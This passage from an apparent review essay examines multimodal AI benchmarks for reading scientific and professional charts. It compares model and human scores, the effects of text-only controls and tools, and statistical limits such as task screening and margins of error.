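| Calculation | 84 | Calculation | 96.5% | 56.4% | 43.6% | 8.5% |
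| Inference | 289 | Visual inference | 91.8% | 81.3% | 75.4% | 42.5% |
| Description | 302 | Mixed | 70.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% | 13.9% |
| Knowledge | 181 | Domain knowledge | 39.0% | 73.7% | 73.0% | 45.4% |
| All | 1,690 | | 85.6% | 81.3% | 75.8% | 27.3% |

Only 11% of the questions need domain knowledge, so the overall score mostly measures ordinary chart reading. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered every knowledge question correctly, its overall score would have risen by less than three points.

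Gemini scored 17 points higher on the knowledge questions, supposedly the deepest, than on the calculation questions. Grading probably explains part of this difference. A calculated answer has to match exactly, while a model judge gives partial credit for knowledge answers, so a vague reply can still earn a decent score.

LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores are stronger evidence that the knowledge questions do not depend much on the charts. The model scored less than 9% on every kind of question about data values. On the knowledge questions, which were meant to require both chart reading and astronomy, it scored 45%, higher than the astronomers. Lenient grading again explains part of this result, since a different automatic measure gives the model only 26%.

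Of the 21 models, 20 outscored the researchers on the knowledge questions. Lu and colleagues suggest that even experts struggle outside their own subfields, which is plausible. The human score of 39% is also imprecise because it comes from about 18 questions, but chance is unlikely to explain the 35-point gap between the researchers and Gemini. Models trained on much of the astronomical literature would have an advantage in recall on these questions.

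But the astronomers may also have lost marks for answering too briefly. The judge checks whether a reply covers the key points of the reference answer, and people often leave out what seems obvious. The astronomers also did worse than Gemini and GPT-4o at describing charts, which doesn't require recalling specialist knowledge.

### Separating recall from chart reading

Text-only controls on other science benchmarks show how large the effect of recall can be. *DISSECT* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 12,000 school-level questions about diagrams in chemistry and biology. Without the images, the models kept on average 37% of their chemistry score and 68% of their biology score, though some of those correct answers were lucky guesses. Most of the pictures are diagrams of molecules, cells or organs, so the percentages can't simply be applied to charts.

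The difference between the subjects is still informative, because a model needs the image to name an unidentified molecule but can say which chamber of the heart receives deoxygenated blood without it. It is easy to overlook how much a model already knows when a question comes with a picture. The heart question appears among the examples even though the annotators kept only questions they thought required the image.

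A question that seems deep can also be answerable without the figure. D'Souza and colleagues design questions using Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from remembering facts to evaluating ideas. Among the deeper ones, they suggest asking why a deposition process needs a purge step. This requires knowledge of chemistry, but a chemist could answer it without seeing the figure.

*CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) includes a control on real multi-panel figures. It has 2,650 four-option questions about research figures, most of them from biology, medicine, materials science and chemistry. The questions come with the necessary definitions and descriptions of the panels, so a model needs less outside knowledge. Six open models answered 247 of the questions twice, once with the figure and once without it. The last column uses the same correction for guessing as for CharXiv.

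| Model | With figure | Without figure | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 67.3% | 34.5% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 53.5% | 31.1% | 32.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 43.3% | 30.6% | 18.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 39.0% | 30.1% | 12.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 38.6% | 33.5% | 7.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36.1% | 31.2% | 7.2% |

The strongest of these models relied heavily on the figures, while for the two InternVL models the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A similar run on AstroChart would take little effort and show how much of the models' 74% on knowledge questions comes from the charts.

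As in ChartR, a model can also misread a chart and still answer correctly. *CrossPanel* reports a check of the explanations behind 251 answers from each of 15 models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the best of them, chose the right option 75.7% of the time, but only 66.1% of its answers were both correct and fully supported by the facts it gave. Across the models, between 8% and 57% of correct answers came with an explicit factual error. In one case, Qwen3.5-4B picked the right cell type but matched the treated samples with the wrong markers.

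Models can also fill gaps in a figure with plausible guesses. Oamen and colleagues blurred labels that could not be worked out from the rest of the figure, then asked models to read them. GPT-5.2 invented an answer in 96% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71%. On clear figures, the two scored similarly on reasoning (78.4% and 81.0%), so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

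### Whether knowledge is what models lack

Lu and colleagues attribute models' errors on AstroChart partly to a lack of scientific knowledge. More recent work suggests that strong models more often fail at reading the figure.

*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) has 161 questions that life scientists wrote about images from laboratory work, such as flow cytometry plots (which sort cells by measured properties), gels and evolutionary trees. The researchers checked that the tasks were not already online, and the images are mostly working data rather than famous findings, so recall should help much less than it does with AstroChart. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best score, 26.5%.

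Between 83% and 93% of each model's failures came from misreading the image, such as miscounting cells or taking a value from the wrong place. Only 2% to 6% came from applying the wrong scientific principle. These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the errors. The misreadings also include mistakes about plot or map conventions, which are a form of domain knowledge.

An experiment in *CrossPanel* helps separate trouble reading a figure from trouble knowing where to look. On 57 questions, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B found the right observation for the right sample 29 times. When told which sample and conditions mattered, but not the measurement, it succeeded 42 times. Giving it enlarged sections of the figure instead raised the number only to 30. The model could often read the values but had been looking at the wrong part of the experiment. Two weaker models did best with both kinds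 of help, so they seem to have had trouble reading the values as well.

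## What models score in 2026 and which charts still defeat them

Most of the errors described so far come from models of 2024 and 2025, and the best models of 2026 no longer make many of them. Garre and colleagues list the top scores of July 2026 as 93% on CharXiv, 86% on ChartMuseum and 72% on ChartQAPro. All these models worked without tools, so they could not crop the image or run code on it.

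Tools matter a good deal on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*, gives two scores each on ChartMuseum and ChartQAPro for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. (Mowshowitz labels the ChartQAPro pair the other way round, but 71.6% fits the no-tools figure of 72%.)

| Benchmark | Best score at release | Mid-2026, no tools | Mid-2026, tools | People |
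|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv, reasoning | 47.1% | 93% | – | 80.5% |
| ChartMuseum | 63.0% | 85.9% | 93.2% | 93% |
| ChartQAPro | 55.8% | 71.6% | 72.9% | about 84% |

Several older findings no longer hold for the leading models. The best model now scores well above humans on CharXiv's reasoning questions, and Claude Mythos 5 with tools matches the human panel on ChartMuseum.

Better visual reading probably explains part of the rise. ChartMuseum has 1,000 test questions, of which 510 are visual. Even if Claude Mythos 5 answered the other 490 perfectly, it needed at least 369 of the visual ones (72%) to score 85.9% overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model of May 2025, scored 53% on the visual questions. Some of the gain could come from memorization, since the benchmark had been public for a year, and *Chartographer* found that scores on ChartMuseum fell by 12 points when the data behind the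 charts changed.

Unlike the other benchmarks, ChartQAPro barely separates these models even though none of them is near 100%. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.4%, Claude Mythos Preview 71.2% and Claude Mythos 5 71.6%. Tools added only 1.3 points to Claude Mythos 5's score, compared with 7.3 on ChartMuseum. If misread marks caused most of the remaining errors, cropping and code should have helped more. Unclear questions, wrong answer keys and strict matching rules may be holding the scores down, but they can't be the whole explanation because the graduate student who provided the human baseline scored about 12 points higher.

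These figures will date quickly too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, reports further improvements in vision.

### A test made of professional charts

Models score lower again on Chartography, which Garre and colleagues published in August 2026. It has 100 tasks, each with its own chart and question. The charts include survival curves, contour maps, candlestick charts of share prices, three-dimensional surfaces and Sankey diagrams, which show flows as bands of varying width. The professionals who wrote the questions had to list every value they read off the chart and every calculation they made.

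Engineering, manufacturing and general science account for most of the tasks. Healthcare and finance have ten each, biology has two and physics one. Eighty-one of the charts come from websites such as those of Wikimedia and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the other 19 were made for the benchmark.

Garre and colleagues tested 18 models from eight developers. They ran several at two levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model writes to itself before answering, for a total of 30 configurations. Each configuration made 2,000 attempts, 20 per task, and its score is the share that passed. The model received the question and the image in one message, with no tools or worked examples.

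The best configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, scored 45.0%. Gemini 3.5 Flash came third with 35.9% and cost far less than most of its competitors. Mistral Large 3 came last with 9.0%. The table shows how effort affected the scores of six of the models.

| Model | Default effort | Raised effort | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.5% | 45.0% | +5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.5% | 34.8% | +5.3 |
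| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.4% | 31.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 29.6% | +15.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 23.6% | 24.4% | +0.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 17.3% | 16.7% | −0.6 |

Twelve models ran at both levels. Eleven did better with more effort, and the median gain was 4.5 points.

### How the models failed

Garre and colleagues describe failures ranging from missing a mark to misusing a chart that the model had read fairly well. In one Sankey task, every model found the largest flow into a sector of the economy but overlooked three thinner flows beside it. In other cases, models picked the right curve but misjudged its position, for example by reading a peak two gridlines too low or assigning a place on a map to the neighbouring contour band.

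Models got some of their lowest scores on three-dimensional surfaces. Two points that look close together on the page can be far apart in the data, so a trained reader follows the perspective gridlines. No model did this, and their answers scattered around the correct value.

The model that answered 101.5 cm instead of 101 to the growth-chart question about a four-year-old girl's height had followed the correct percentile curve. This question counts as value retrieval on the depth scale, because a reader who knows what a percentile curve is only has to go up from the age and across to the height.

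The pipe-outlet question is much deeper. It concerns a riprap apron, a bed of loose rock that keeps the water leaving a pipe from washing away the ground. The question gives a pipe 48 inches across and a flow of 73 cubic feet per second, and asks for the minimum width of the apron at its downstream end. The expert's solution has three steps:

1. Find the curve for a 48-inch pipe. It starts at a flow higher than 73, so the chart has no value for this case.
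2. Follow standard practice and use the lowest value on the curve, which gives an apron length of 26 feet.
3. Add the diameter of the pipe, 4 feet, to get a width of 30 feet. Answers from 29 to 31 pass.

One model extended the curve beyond its plotted range and read a length of about 32 feet. It then used an invented formula that adds three times the diameter, and answered 12 + 32 = 44. Either mistake alone would have made the answer wrong, since the wrong length gives 36 and the wrong formula gives 38. Extending a rising curve towards smaller flows should give less than 26 feet, so the model probably misread the curve as well.

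According to Garre and colleagues, every model missed the rule about the lowest plotted value. The rule does not appear on the chart, and a careful reader who is not an engineer would have no reason to guess it. CharXiv excludes this kind of knowledge by design.

### Whether perception is the main limit

Garre and colleagues conclude that perception is often the bottleneck, because many failed attempts applied a sound procedure to a misread value. They predict that models would score substantially higher if they read charts more accurately, even without better reasoning.

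The effort results give this view only modest support. More reasoning can't correct a misread value if the model never looks at the chart again, and in some attempts a model reasoned at length from a value it had misread. But GPT-5.4 more than doubled its score with more effort. It may have reasoned better or used the extra effort to check what it saw. Each developer also defines its own effort settings, so a small gain can mean that the default setting already included a lot of reasoning.

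A better test came a few weeks later, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reported Chartography scores with and without tools. The tools let the models crop the image and write code to analyse it. Each score is an average over five runs at maximum effort.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% |
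| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |

The best score of 45% applies only to models that must answer from a single look at the image. Claude Fable 5.1 failed 57.4% of its attempts without tools and 13.8% with them.

Cropping adds no detail to a picture, so the information must have been in the original image. Code can also turn a visual estimate into a measurement. Suppose the gridlines for 100 and 105 cm on a growth chart lie at pixel rows 400 and 350, and the curve is at row 390 for the age in question. The curve is a fifth of the way from the lower gridline to the upper one, so the height is 100 + 5 × (10/50) = 101 cm.

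These results are strong evidence for the perception view. A cropping tool does not teach a model hydraulic engineering, so lack of knowledge probably did not cause most of the failed attempts. Tools also narrowed the gap between the three models from 13 points to about 3, which suggests that the models differed more in perception than in reasoning. Better perception may not explain the whole gain, because code also does arithmetic reliably and gives a model more chances to notice a mistake. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, since Claude Fable 5.1's training data ends in June 2026, before the benchmark came out, though most of the charts were already online.

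In research on data extraction, He and colleagues similarly found that models usually reproduce the data table's rows and columns correctly even when they get the values on unlabeled charts wrong. One of the five practitioners they interviewed had often seen a model repeat one number down several cells in place of the real values. All five relied mainly on interactive software, which let them see where each measured point lay on the chart.

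However, "perception" includes finding the right mark as well as seeing it clearly. In *CrossPanel*, telling a model which sample to look at helped far more than enlarging the figure. A model that crops an image has to decide where to crop, so tools may help partly by improving its search for the right mark.

If perception is the main limit, Chartography is harder than CharXiv but doesn't always test deeper reasoning. A model that reasons correctly about growth charts can still fail the growth-chart question because its answer is off by half a centimetre. A low score therefore shows that a model is unreliable at reading professional charts unaided, but not whether it could have drawn the right conclusion from a correct reading.

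### How much weight the 45% can bear

Garre and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, so the score does not estimate how often models fail on professional charts in general. Suppose a model can do 70 of 100 candidate tasks, including 30 that every model passes. Screening removes those 30, leaving 70 tasks, of which the model can do 40, so its score drops from 70% to 57%. Garre and colleagues do not report how many tasks they removed or which models they used for screening. Those models could be at a disadvantage against models that were not used.

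The published margin of error is also easy to misread. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is 45.0% ± 1.1 points. The paper doesn't explain the calculation, but a margin this narrow makes sense only if it describes the variation between repeated attempts at the same 100 tasks. With a different 100 tasks, the score could change much more. In the extreme case where a model always passes or always fails a given task, the 95% margin is

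1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.098,

or about ±10 points. Twenty attempts per task do little to reduce this, because they add no new charts. Comparisons between models are safer than the absolute scores, since all the models faced the same tasks.

The sample is also too small to rank chart types. The released data do not label tasks by type, so the finding that three-dimensional surfaces are especially hard rests on the researchers' own analysis. Three experts checked every task, but there is no human baseline showing how often a professional's first answer would fall within the accepted range. Such a baseline would be useful for the growth chart, where half a centimetre decides the result.

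The four researchers work for Surge AI, which sells data for training and evaluating models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that models still fail at expert work. But the reported scores look sound, because the researchers released the tasks and the code, and Anthropic's own test of Claude Fable 5 without tools gave 36.6%, close to their 34.8%. The commercial interest is a better reason to be cautious about the choice of tasks and the headline, which would look quite different if the models had been allowed to crop the charts.

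### Several charts at once

Other researchers have tried to make chart questions harder by adding charts. This can make a question deeper if the answer depends on how the charts relate to each other, or it can just give the model more chances to make mistakes.

In *LongChart VQA*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) generated sets of 3 to 18 related charts, with an average of 31 questions per set. They drew up a network of quantities that depend on one another, such as a price index and the inflation rate. They then had a language model invent data for the independent quantities and calculated the rest, so the charts in a set are always consistent with each other. The benchmark has 557 images and 2,876 questions.

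The network also gives each question a number of computation steps, from zero to eight. The researchers tested each model under two conditions. Suppose a question asks which of the four town libraries has the most visits per member. In the "in-depth" condition, the model gets only two charts, one showing visits and the other showing members, and has to divide visits by members. In the "extended context" condition, it also gets a third chart that plots visits per member, so it has more to look through but less to calculate.

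| | Extended context | In-depth |
|---|---|---|
| People | 83.1% | – |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 79.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 50.8% | 47.1% |
| Ten models, questions with five steps | 53.7% | 33.8% |
| Ten models, questions with more than six steps | 46.1% | 15.3% |

ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro did slightly better than people, so a large number of charts doesn't by itself defeat a strong model. The overall human score of 83.1% is a little uncertain, because it doesn't fit with people's scores of about 82% on each of the three question types. Many of the other models are small, cheap versions.

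Xiao and colleagues conclude that extra steps lower accuracy more than extra charts do. The results support this but don't show that the longer questions are deeper. As with LegendBench's chains, accumulating errors could explain most of the decline. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete five steps correctly 33% of the time and eight steps 17% of the time, which is close to the in-depth results. The questions also avoid outside knowledge, and a long chain of calculations still counts as calculation on the depth scale.

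The multi-chart benchmark that Efat and colleagues released in April 2026 uses 534 real figures from computer science papers, containing 2,297 charts in total. None of its 2,694 questions specifies which panel to look at. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave models 365 questions that could be answered from a single chart, along with either that chart alone or a combined image of several charts. The three proprietary models' accuracy was 27 to 37 points lower with the combined image.

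That is a large drop for questions that required no deeper reasoning than before, but part of it may be unfair to the models. The researchers replaced phrases such as "the first chart" in the original questions with "the chart", so when three charts are shown, a question about the highest value in "the chart" may have three defensible answers.

Another problem with the main results is who wrote the questions. People wrote 519 of them, and GPT-4.1 wrote the other 2,175, which are the drafts left after the researchers discarded about half.

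| Model | Questions by people | Questions by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.0% | 80.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.0% | 86.0% |

Of the three models, GPT-4.1 scored lowest on the questions people wrote and highest on the questions it wrote itself. A benchmark with only model-written questions would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

On the human-written questions, nearly all the models did best on structure, worse on reasoning and worst on retrieving data. Among the questions that every model got wrong, the most common errors were following the wrong line, misreading a value and choosing the wrong panel. As with Chartography, the models mostly had trouble finding and reading marks. These models date from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

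In October, *Do you "see" what I "see"?* (Evans, Naiman and colleagues, 2026) tested cheaper versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude on 200 generated figures containing line plots, scatter plots, histograms and contour plots. About 41% of the figures have more than one panel. The questions cover three levels: what is in the figure, statistics such as the mean, and trends such as whether a distribution is skewed. The researchers left testing domain knowledge for later work.

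The models generally became less accurate as figures gained panels and marks, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and GPT-5.4 mini with high reasoning effort, recognised plot types about equally well however many panels there were. All the models counted the bars of simple histograms well but tended to undercount when there were many bars. Evans and colleagues plot results for elements and statistics, not trends, so the plotted results provide the least evidence about the level closest to visual inference.

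No question in this dataset requires combining values from different panels, according to its paper. The dataset mainly tests whether a model can find the right panel in a crowded figure and read it. That is worth testing, since the paper cites estimates that 30% to 60% of scientific charts have several panels, but finding the panel adds steps without requiring deeper reasoning.

Several panels can make a question deeper when one changes the meaning of another. Suppose the invented chart of drug concentrations had a second panel showing the same two drugs after a much smaller dose, and drug B's line, straight in the first panel, curved and flattened like drug A's. Together, the panels would make a stronger case that drug B saturates its enzymes than either would alone, because the line is straight only when there is enough of the drug to keep the enzymes fully occupied. To answer, a model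 would have to compare the shapes of two lines and know why the difference matters, without needing to read any values.
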